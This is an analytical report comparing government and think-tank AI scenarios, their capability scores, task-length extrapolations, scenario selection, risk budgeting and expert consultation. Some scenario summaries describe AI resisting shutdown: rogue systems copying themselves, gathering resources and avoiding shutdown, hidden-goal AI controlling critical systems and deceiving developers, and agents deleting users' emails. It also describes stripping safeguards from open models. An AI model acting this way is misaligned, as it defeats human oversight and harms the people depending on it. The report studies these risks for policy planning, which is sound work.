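In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, developers fail to give models a workable memory. The score for knowledge, learning and memory drops from 4 to 3. Problem solving also drops from 4 to 3, and social interaction drops to 2, because both depend on remembering context. These systems can complete multi-step tasks and produce useful creative work, but they tend to fail when they have to remember something new. For example, a hospital could ask one to draft letters but might have to explain the ward's procedures again every morning.

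The "Digital-Only AI" variant keeps most of the cognitive gains of Progress Continues, but its scores for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2. In "Simple Robots", a variant of Progress Slows, both physical scores rise to 3. At that level, robots can complete tasks with several steps even if the lighting, weather or surrounding clutter changes.

Other variants include AI that solves harder problems only in narrow fields, agents that can handle simple computer tasks, and systems with poor social skills. At the top of the range, "AGI" scores 5 on every ability, and "Superintelligence" scores above 5 on seven scales, although 5 is their official maximum. The variants are probably more useful to a single ministry than the main scenarios, because few policies depend on all nine abilities.

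### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Each scenario also has a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, though the AI may finish much sooner. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system, and estimate the length at which its success rate drops to 50% or 80%.

Hobbs and colleagues use data from METR, the organisation whose software tests the UK government also cites. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario changes that doubling time by a different rule. The paper has a chart of the 80% horizons but prints 2030 figures only for 50% success. Its 50% figure for Progress Continues implies eight doublings, or 56 months of growth, by mid-2030. Applying the same period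 to the 80% horizon gives these results:

| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Growth stops at twice the current length | 1 | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.6 | about 11 hours |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 8 | about 111 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 15 | more than a month |

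For Progress Continues, the calculation is 26 × 2⁸ = 6,656 minutes, or nearly three working weeks. In Progress Slows, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and the fifth is still under way in mid-2030. In Progress Accelerates, the first three take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months, later ones keep getting shorter, and the horizon passes one month in autumn 2029. These intervals never total more than 70 months, so the formula would produce an infinitely long task in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they assume the measure is no longer useful beyond that.

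They count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends. A full-time employee works about 170 hours a month, less than a quarter of that. The "24 days" they give for software at 50% success in Progress Continues is therefore about 585 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. In the summary of the same scenario, AI does professional tasks that take a person about a month with high reliability. For software, that description understates AI's capabilities at 50% success but overstates them at 80%, where the figure is 111 hours, about two thirds of a working month, and one attempt in five still fails.

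The annex also contains an error. Its text gives GPT-5's horizon at 50% success as 217 minutes, but its table of starting values lists 137 minutes for software. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes, somebody probably misread the time as 217. The projections use 137, so the error doesn't affect them.

The assumed rate of change has a much larger effect. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and calculate that Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, or in 2034 if each were 3% faster. With no acceleration, AI would reach the same level by 2037. The starting doubling time of seven months is uncertain too. The Government Office for Science repeats it, but also cites METR figures that rose 180-fold in the 23 months to February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. At that rate, even Progress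 Continues would pass the one-month limit in 2028.

### Do test results carry over to work?

These numbers come from tests, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that test questions often end up in training data, where models can memorise the answers, and that developers tune their models to do well on prominent tests. Most tests also consist of short tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike teaching a child or designing a building.

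They reply that AI is improving on the missing kinds of task too. METR's tests include longer tasks. People judge the answers on LMArena, so it can cover vague requests and work that is hard to check. Its ten top-ranked text models in September 2025 were all released that year. AI is also getting better, though from a low starting point, at tasks that change as it works, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen.

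The LMArena evidence is the least convincing, because the GPT-5 episode suggests that users also vote on tone. More seriously, developers can most easily train models on abilities they can measure. Hobbs and colleagues themselves expect faster progress on those abilities, so tests will tend to exaggerate progress on others.

A related objection is that software results may not apply to other work. Hobbs and colleagues respond by extrapolating METR's figures for several other fields, all at a 50% success rate. The days and months in the table again count 24 hours per day.

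| Task | Latest horizon | Doubling time | Mid-2030, Progress Slows | Mid-2030, Progress Continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days |
| Competition maths | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | more than a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | more than a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
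| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |

The software horizon is the best-measured part of a scenario, but it is a poor summary of the whole. Horizons for other digital tasks grow at a fairly similar rate, but their lengths differ. AI's horizon was 76 times as long for software as for computer use. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that horizons at 80% success are five to ten times shorter, which would put computer use at between 11 and 22 seconds. Computer use nevertheless overtakes software by 2030 in Progress Continues, but only if a trend measured on few data points lasts another five years. Driving improves so slowly that its result is the same in Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

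Experiments with people at work offer a more direct check, but their results conflict. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This shows that an assistant that passes coding tests can still slow down an expert. The trials all used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish how AI will affect productivity in 2030.

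Tests based on real jobs narrow the gap but don't close it. In one test covering 44 occupations, expert graders rated the leading AI system's work as equal to or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. But each task came with precise instructions, involved no conversation with colleagues, and required little unwritten knowledge of the workplace. An official who used that figure to estimate how many jobs AI could do would leave out much of what those jobs involve.

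### The UK's three trajectories

The UK's June 2026 scenarios describe AI's abilities mainly in words. The Government Office for Science sets out three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and, in fields such as software, completes work that would take an experienced person days. People remain better at strategy, negotiation, building relationships and sensitive judgements. If progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a month or longer. People still set the general direction. In a take-off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals for any length of time.

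The UK trajectories correspond roughly to the OECD's three faster scenarios. The UK set has no equivalent of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, since even its slowest trajectory leads to AI well beyond the systems of 2026. A department that used only the UK set would never check whether its plans depended on further progress. For example, it could miss that its budget counts on savings from AI that doesn't exist yet.

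The two sets are similar partly because some of the same people worked on both. The Government Office for Science thanks a Hamish Hobbs, presumably the OECD paper's lead drafter, among its outside experts. One of the OECD's nine interviewees, Jonas Sandbrink, leads strategic awareness work at the AI Security Institute, which helped produce the UK scenarios. Agreement between the two sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

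The UK also gives each scenario a capability score of 1, 3 or 5, but these scores aren't comparable with the OECD's. A UK score of 1 describes AI substantially better than today's, while level 1 on an OECD scale describes problems solved long ago. A UK score of 5 means outperforming experts at nearly everything, while an OECD 5 means roughly matching people at one ability.

The Government Office for Science also used METR's data, but cautioned that they come from structured tasks with checkable answers and don't directly measure messier work, so it combined them with other evidence and expert judgement. This is sensible given the tests' limits, but it makes the trajectories harder to update. Revising the UK's descriptions means asking experts again, whereas anyone can put a new starting value into the OECD's formulas and get new horizons within minutes.

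Many officials will still find a description in words more useful than a score. An education ministry can do more with the statement that people remain better at negotiating and setting goals than with a 3 for social interaction. But the UK doesn't list the cognitive tasks it means or explain how to count them, so two officials could assess the same AI system in 2030 and disagree about whether it matched people at "most" of them.

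## How units choose scenarios and map risks onto them

An AI's level of capability settles only a small part of a scenario. The same AI could belong to two companies or be available for anyone to download, and it could work reliably or escape its operators' control. The UK team therefore combines capability with several other uncertainties, which produces too many scenarios for officials to read.

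### From 32 combinations to five

The procedure dates from 2023 and appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With help from outside experts, the team listed 27 questions about the future of AI, such as whether models would learn to improve themselves and what the public would think of them. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For control and access, the first was that a few large companies own the leading models and everyone else has to go through them, and the second was that start-ups and open-source developers also have powerful models, which people run on their own machines.

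Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To remove those that made no sense, the team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs. If two outcomes contradict each other, all eight combinations that contain both have to go, because the other three uncertainties can each go either way.

For example, one rule in the Government Office for Science's 2026 evidence annex is that AI would displace large numbers of workers only if many organisations adopted it.

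| Adoption | Job losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | Strike out, because firms that barely use AI can't replace many workers with it |
| High | Low | Keep, because firms may use AI to help their staff |
| High | High | Keep |

Adding capability as a third uncertainty doubles the list to eight combinations, of which the rule removes two. Pairing low capability with high job losses does not justify removing any more, because the office thinks only that weaker AI is "likely" to displace fewer workers, which makes the pairing unlikely but not contradictory. The adoption rule is also less firm than the table suggests. The same annex notes that uneven adoption could still cause significant job losses, for example if a few very large employers automated heavily while most firms did nothing.

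These judgements matter because a few rules can remove most of the futures. Ruling out four contradictory pairs can be enough to cut 32 combinations to 13, the number that survived in 2023. The methodology chapter gives that number but doesn't list the 19 rejected combinations or the reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the team rejected a future that now looks plausible.

Experts then voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. A vote like this can leave gaps, since people may choose scenarios that are good individually but don't cover the range together. In the 2023 set, no scenario scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

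### What changed in 2026

The office kept the five uncertainties, changed some of their names and contents, and added a sixth for job losses. It had previously treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI, but either can change without the other. Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations, but the office describes no new elimination or vote, only rewriting the evidence, the scales and the stories. Four of the five scenarios also have a clear predecessor in the old set, so the futures that the team discarded in 2023 are probably still excluded.

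Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, as in 2023, but the office has since redefined the two ends of each scale. The larger change is a new scenario, Augmented Growth, which the office added to balance risks with opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately left out largely favourable futures because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Officials then had no easy way to check whether a costly precaution would be wasted if things went fairly well.

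In the table, a higher security score means safer AI.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Fake media undermines elections; a fall in AI investment hurts the economy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Frequent cyberattacks; AI systems escape their operators; many countries depend on Chinese models |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Workers lose skills and struggle when AI fails; some countries may secretly ignore safety standards |
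| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels; profits go abroad; open models help criminals |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems; an arms race makes war more likely |

The security score combines the risk that AI doesn't do what its operators intend with the risk that people use AI to cause harm, although different departments deal with each. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4, for almost opposite reasons. In Slow Burn, AI agents sometimes delete their users' emails or fall under hackers' control, but defences generally keep up with attacks. In Transformation Economy, AI systems mostly behave as intended, but serious misuse continues. An official who works on cybercrime would learn little from the shared score.

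The 2026 set also has no scenario in which AI surpasses human experts and stays under control. Take-Off is the only one with a capability score of 5, and it has the lowest security score. Its 2023 predecessor, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, but the office merged it with a more dangerous scenario and lowered the safety score to 1. A finance ministry that wanted to study how superhuman AI would affect tax revenue would now have to remove the rogue AI from Take-Off first.

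### Two futures with the same capability

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the best evidence in the set that capability alone doesn't determine risk. Both follow the slowest of the three UK trajectories, and the office uses almost the same words for both to describe what AI can do.

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 |
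| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, which looks like a mistake.)

The scenarios differ mainly in who has the models. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are nearly as good as the best private ones. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a little more training, and no company can monitor how they use it or switch it off. Criminals and hostile states use these models to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In Slow Burn, equally skilled AI helps attackers, but it also finds and repairs security flaws, and new software has fewer of them.

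However, organisations in Open Frontier also give AI more freedom to act, and countries cooperate less, so comparing the two scenarios can't show how much of the extra harm comes from open models. The scenarios also rest on judgement rather than experiments. Experts think open models are harder to control, and the team wrote that belief into the story. The office's annex gives the counterargument that outsiders can test open models more thoroughly.

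In Open Frontier, rogue AI systems coordinate large numbers of copies of themselves, gather resources and avoid attempts to shut them down. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's capability score, under which AI is poor at open-ended tasks and can't work for long without human help. The hacking campaigns are more convincing, because AI already outperforms experts at cybersecurity in both futures and a human criminal can supply the missing judgement. A department with limited time should probably plan for the hacking campaigns first.

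### Leaving out the government's response

The office includes actions by other governments in its five scenarios but leaves out new UK policies so that officials can test their own. For example, officials would find it hard to judge whether a licensing law for powerful models was worth having if the scenario already contained one.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains several ideas to test. It lists gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. That power could work against a company that serves British customers from its own data centres. It would do much less in Open Frontier, where people have copies of the model on their own computers, or in Take-Off, where an American public-private partnership controls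 the most dangerous system. Officials can see these limits because the scenarios don't assume that the UK has already solved the problem.

The rule makes the scenarios less realistic, as the office admitted in 2023 when it said it was "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The assumption is hardest to believe when conditions are worst. In Transformation Economy, ministers introduce nothing new even though unemployment has reached recession levels, large crowds are protesting against AI and AI is the deciding issue in elections. An official who tests a proposal against this scenario is comparing it with total inaction, which makes almost any proposal look good. It would be fairer to compare it with the policies the government already has under way.

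The office doesn't apply the rule consistently either. Augmented Growth is safe partly because allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, so British ministers must have helped to agree the standards. The most favourable scenario therefore contains a British policy that the others lack. The office could avoid both problems by including existing laws and spending in each published scenario and marking them clearly so that officials could take them out, but someone would have to revise the scenarios whenever the law changed.

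### Scenarios that include treaties

*The future of AI*, from the think tank that published Juijn's brief, the Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, each with two endings. Government action is one of the building blocks of these scenarios. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a serious incident slows development. In Arms Race, the US and China compete. In Take-off, AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

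The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI. The Centre's researchers then discarded some combinations and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

The researchers publish examples of scenarios they discarded, so outsiders can challenge their choices. They ruled out scenarios with an arms race but no AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. This is questionable, because governments could start racing when they expect such AI, years before anyone builds it. The researchers also dropped scenarios with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which they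 considered plausible but less relevant to policy. The remaining scenarios are therefore not evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

Unlike the UK team, the Centre gives training compute figures for its scenarios. It starts from 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2024. In Plateau, the largest run grows 2.5-fold in the first year, and the growth factor then shrinks by 30% a year. In Take-off, growth starts at 3.5-fold and the factor shrinks by 10% a year. On these assumptions, the largest run in Plateau would peak at about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, and the largest in Take-off would reach about 1.7×10²⁹ by 2030, roughly 70 times as much. The Centre wrote the stories first and chose growth rates to match, which reverses the order of the quantitative work that Juijn wanted. The figures therefore illustrate the scenarios more than they test them.

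The paired endings help officials find warning signs because they show which event to watch for. Both endings of Plateau share a history until mid-2027, when a fictional company finishes a huge training run. If the resulting model disappoints, investment falls and people get used to cheap, modest AI. If it succeeds, a rival publishes an open model of similar ability, outsiders remove its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops and local governments. The UK scenarios are separate from the start, so officials have to work out for themselves where one would turn into another.

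### Leaving out the odds

Neither set of scenarios includes probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation can't remove the deep uncertainty around AI, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but preferred readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. A scenario's probability, taken literally, would also be close to zero, because a story with dozens of details will almost never come true in full. And the UK scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

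These are good reasons not to put a percentage on a whole scenario, but units can still put one on a single event, such as a cyberattack by AI that closes several hospitals before 2029. Forecasters often estimate the chances of events that have never happened.

As with the OECD's set, readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely, which would give Take-Off's rogue AI a 20% chance. In its findings, the office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. The office apparently considers this part of Open Frontier unlikely, but readers have to compare two chapters to notice.

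### How to budget for a catastrophe of unknown probability

A ministry can't multiply the damage from Take-Off by a probability that nobody has given it. But it can calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ (damage × share of the damage it prevents)

Suppose a programme costs $200 million and would prevent a tenth of the expected damage from a $100 billion attack. The Centre for Future Generations uses $100 billion in economic damage as one threshold for large-scale misuse. The break-even probability of such an attack is $200 million divided by $10 billion, or 2%. Ministers who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 30% can still agree to fund the programme. They need a more careful forecast only if they think the chance is close to 2%.

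The break-even probability also depends heavily on how well the precaution works. If the programme prevented only a hundredth of the damage, it would be 20%. Officials can use the scenarios to check whether a measure would do anything at all in each one. Extra police officers who specialise in online fraud would be valuable in Open Frontier but could do nothing about the hidden goals of the AI in Take-Off.

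The method can't help the ministry choose between precautions against the largest disasters. The office warns that Take-Off could end in an existential threat, and if the damage is almost unlimited, the break-even probability is almost zero. Every precaution with even the slightest effect would then pass, and the ministry couldn't afford them all. To choose between them, it would need to estimate which reduces the danger most per pound. If they address different catastrophes, it would also need some idea of which catastrophe is more likely.

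Governments can justify some spending without estimating how likely each scenario is, because it is useful in all of them. Attackers use AI in all five UK futures, so better cyber defence would help in each. In 2023 the Government Office for Science listed other measures that a government was unlikely to regret, including AI training for the public and stronger international cooperation. A budget made up only of such measures could still fail to address the catastrophic scenario, since teaching people to use AI safely won't contain a system that deceives its developers.

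For the worst scenarios, a ministry could pay for small preparations now and agree in advance which warning signs would trigger more. This saves money if the danger never arrives, but fails if it arrives faster than the ministry can react, as it might in the Take-Off scenario, where AI ability leaps in 2029. Measures that take years, such as training specialists or building back-up systems for hospitals and power grids, would have to start before the warning signs appeared. The ministry would therefore want forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will appear, and the companies that build the models may be best able to make them.

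### The EU asks developers for dates

The EU already has a way of obtaining such forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful models can show that they meet the AI Act's safety requirements. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers (levels of dangerous capability) and explain what safeguards each tier would require. They also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. METR's template safety framework (2025) includes a section for these estimates, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

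A company might forecast a 50% chance that by mid-2027 it will have a model that could give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack. Someone can later check whether that happened, which nobody can do with the Slow Burn scenario. These forecasts cover much less than a scenario, since they leave out jobs, elections and relations between countries. The AI Office's duty of confidentiality also prevents other public bodies from simply reading the companies' estimates.

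Combining the estimates could get around this. In spring 2026 the Commission discussed the idea with companies that had signed the Code, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Participants considered merging the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view, which they could update regularly and use in their risk assessments.

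The AI Office or an independent institute could define one tier for all companies, collect an estimate from each and publish only the combined result. Publishing an average could make the danger look less than half as likely as it is. Suppose three companies each see a 30% chance of reaching the tier by the end of 2027. The average is 30%, but a government preparing for the danger needs to know when the first company will get there. If the three chances were independent, the probability that at least one company succeeds would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The companies use similar chips and methods, so they are likely to succeed or fail together to some extent, and the right figure is probably between 30% and 66%.

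The calculation is meaningless if the companies forecast different events. One company's tier might begin when a model helps a beginner, and another's when it helps an expert. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms still partly depend on the companies' own definitions. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind their safety claims, such as when they stop testing. This would show which tiers are comparable, but companies could still make different choices. To combine their forecasts, the Office would also need every company to agree to predict the same few test results.

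Companies also have reasons to bias their estimates. A company close to a tier may prefer to give a late date, since reaching the tier would oblige it to add safeguards. Another may give an early date to impress investors. The AI Office could compare old estimates with what happened, but companies run many of the tests that decide whether a model has reached a tier, so a company could make a late forecast come true by testing less thoroughly. The Office has had some protection against this since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI, because the Office can now evaluate models itself.

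Publishing a combined forecast could make the next one worse. The Code allows companies to take joint forecasts into account when they make their own. If each company moves its estimate towards the industry figure, the estimates will agree more closely but contain less information. Companies should therefore submit their own numbers before they see anyone else's.

Competition law is another obstacle. It restricts rivals from exchanging product plans, which they could use to coordinate, and the date when a company expects to have a much more capable model is close to a product plan. An average hides individual answers only if enough companies take part. With three companies, each could subtract its own estimate and learn the average of the other two. The collector could publish wide date ranges or wait some months before publishing, but either would make the estimates less useful to a government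 that wants early warning.

The Commission doesn't appear to have settled on a method. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, and mentions no decision on joint forecasts. The participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which deal with cases where a company considers building more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Joint forecasts could make them more tempting to use, since a company that expects its rivals to pass a dangerous tier soon may start preparing to do the same.

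Later guidance covers a different part of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how companies should decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk. If companies also made a named person responsible for the tier forecasts, the AI Office would know whom to question when an estimate was badly wrong.

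## Who takes part from universities, companies and civil society

Juijn wanted the EU's foresight unit to work with academics and civil society when it mapped the risks in each scenario. Outsiders can supply evidence, judge whether a scenario is plausible, review a draft, or say which future they want. Expertise helps with the first three, but it gives nobody a better claim to decide which future is desirable, so a unit can consult many experts and still know little about what the public wants.

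The table shows who did each job in the main exercises. It includes two EU bodies that advised on AI without writing scenarios: a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre and the Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which the Commission convened in 2026.

| Exercise | Supplied evidence | Judged plausibility | Reviewed drafts | Said which futures they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Experts from companies, universities and government | The same experts, and later the public | Experts | 32 members of the public |
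| UK, 2026 | Officials and outside experts | Officials and outside experts | Outside experts | Nobody directly; the team used existing surveys |
| OECD, 2026 | Nine interviewees | The interviewees and an expert group | The expert group | Nobody for this paper; the expert group did so earlier |
| Joint Research Centre pool | 15 outside experts | Not part of the task | Invited reviewers | Not part of the task |
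| EU Expert Forum | More than 100 experts | The same experts | Not described | The same experts, through their recommendations |

### The UK's outside experts

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking for its first scenarios and a separate paper on the risks of advanced AI, so fewer may have worked on the scenarios. It worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result.

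The office thanks 29 outside experts by name. Eight of them worked for companies that develop AI. Six were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, one was at IBM, and one had posts at both New York University and Anthropic. None worked for OpenAI. Most of the others were academics, including several medical researchers, a law professor and an ethicist. Outside experts attended the workshops, but the office doesn't say who voted on which scenarios to keep, so it's unclear whether company employees helped choose them.

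In 2026 the office named 16 outside contributors:

| Affiliation | Number | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | Four at Cambridge, two at Oxford, one each at Liverpool and Virginia |
| Think tanks, research institutes and nonprofits | 5 | Alan Turing Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Tony Blair Institute, Windfall Trust |
| Companies | 3 | Google DeepMind, IBM and Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy |

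Four of the 16 had also contributed in 2023, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Outsiders may have had a smaller part the second time. The 2026 report's acknowledgements list 13 government departments and bodies as contributors to the workshops, and credit the outsiders with peer review, advice or both. But according to the Government Office for Science, peer reviewers prompted the team to treat job losses as a separate critical uncertainty.

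No trade union, consumer group, employers' association or civil liberties organisation is on the list. This is a particular weakness because the scenarios include unemployment at recession levels. The contributors include economists who study AI and jobs, but a union could have described how employers were already using AI and which changes their staff would resist. The office's own evidence annex lists workers' resistance among the things that could slow automation. A consumer group could have described the experiences of people who had lost money to AI-assisted fraud.

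There are gaps within government too. The 13 bodies don't include the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. The Competition and Markets Authority took part in 2023 but isn't on the 2026 list, even though control of AI by a few companies is central to several scenarios. The team may still have had some of these two bodies' knowledge, because the lists may be incomplete and the AI and the Future of Work Unit draws on several departments.

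A department can fill such gaps when it adapts the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check its own versions. Patient experience was one of its topics, but its published description of the interviews doesn't mention any patients.

### Asking 32 members of the public

The UK's 2023 exercise is the only one of the five that asked ordinary people about the scenarios. The office commissioned the work from a research company, Thinks, with support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In three locations, Thinks brought together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each person attended two workshops.

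The first workshop was face to face. Participants discussed what they already knew about AI, then considered how much safety, capability, use and constraints should matter for its future in the UK. They read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each, and revisited their priorities. In the second workshop, held online, they checked the researchers' account of what they had said and proposed what the government, businesses, schools and individuals should do.

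Participants wanted AI to be useful, but agreed that developers should put safety measures in place before making it more capable. Their main fears were mass unemployment, an unfair division of the gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and human contact. They saw medicine as one of the most promising uses. They thought government and regulators were responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, and supported using taxes to pay for retraining.

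Participants' favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which the technology improves more slowly than people expected. One liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". This preference complicates the finding about safety, because the office gave AI Disappoints a safety score of 4 but gave 5 to AI Disrupts the Workforce, a scenario that exemplified participants' fears about unemployment. Either participants cared about jobs more than their stated priorities suggest, or they counted a secure job as part of safety. A minister who took "safety first" to mean only better testing of AI models would overlook their concern about jobs.

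Support for "constraints" is also hard to interpret, because Thinks defined the word to include both regulation and limited access to data and powerful computers. Participants who approved of constraints might have disagreed about which kind they wanted. Their separate comments about responsibility are better evidence that they wanted regulation.

The office acknowledged that its deliberately difficult scenarios probably made risks easier to discuss than benefits. Facilitators explained the design to participants, but participants still had no favourable scenario to consider. The design doesn't explain all of their worry, since they expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario.

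The sample was too small to show how common these views were. Thinks chose the 32 participants for variety rather than at random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The office admitted that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. It didn't call the participants "informed citizens", a term for people who have had time to study a subject in depth before giving their views. The experts it consulted agreed that the government would need a much larger public dialogue before designing rules for AI.

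There is little sign that the workshops changed the scenarios. Participants saw them only after the office had chosen all five, so they could comment on them but couldn't propose others. The office did include two of the participants' conclusions, on safety and on the government's responsibilities, among the main findings of its report. It also listed three choices on which people disagree: how open AI models should be, how fast development should go, and who should benefit. Participants generally wanted slower, safer development and the gains shared more widely, and some doubted that everyone should have access to the most powerful models.

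The 2026 report describes no new public engagement. For public opinion, the office relied on surveys by DSIT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the polling company Ipsos. Surveys reach many more people than a workshop, but respondents haven't read the scenarios or heard them challenged. The office suggests that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, so its scenarios include the public's reaction, even though it didn't ask the public about them.

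A second round would also have been a fairer test than the first, because the new set includes a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. The team could have shown all five scenarios to one group and only the four harsher ones to another. Comparing the two groups' answers would have shown how much the choice of scenarios shaped people's views.

### The OECD's interviews and expert group

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people from Europe, Asia and North and South America. Eight worked at universities and the ninth at the UK's AI Security Institute, and none is listed as a company employee. The interviewees were computer scientists and roboticists, which suits a paper about what AI will be able to do, but a panel like this would be poorly suited to judging how quickly hospitals or small firms will adopt AI.

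The interviewees themselves recognised a limit to technical expertise, pointing out that how much human involvement an AI system needs depends partly on how people choose to design it. A computer scientist can say whether an AI system could run a benefits office without staff, but whether it should is a question for the people who work there and those who depend on it. The OECD paper's method did not include consulting them.

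Hobbs and colleagues also thank nine national delegations, from Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the UK, for their contributions. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, isn't among them. The paper doesn't show what any delegation asked to change, so readers can't tell whether governments softened the conclusions.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which reviewed the draft scenarios, also has the wider task of providing insights into future milestones, benefits, risks and policies, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023). An early survey covered 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions), according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). OECD staff had drawn up the items from research and earlier discussions.

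The group also set out desirable and undesirable futures, then explored how governments might reach the good ones and avoid the bad, according to a later meeting summary (OECD, 2024). These preferences came from AI experts, who may value different things from the public. The UK workshops suggest one possible difference, because participants there were most comfortable with a future in which AI achieved relatively little.

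Outsiders see only part of these discussions. According to an OECD summary (2025), one meeting was mainly for group members, though delegates and other experts from the OECD's network could join. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. People may speak more frankly under this rule, especially if they disagree with their employer. But readers of the summary can't tell whether a claim about fast progress came from an independent professor or from someone selling AI.

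### The EU's expert bodies

The European Commission has several groups of outside advisers on AI, with different rules about who can join. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, set up a pool of 15 external experts who worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. The Centre published their six studies in October 2025. The experts examined questions that the AI Act leaves open, such as how to measure training compute and when a model counts as general-purpose.

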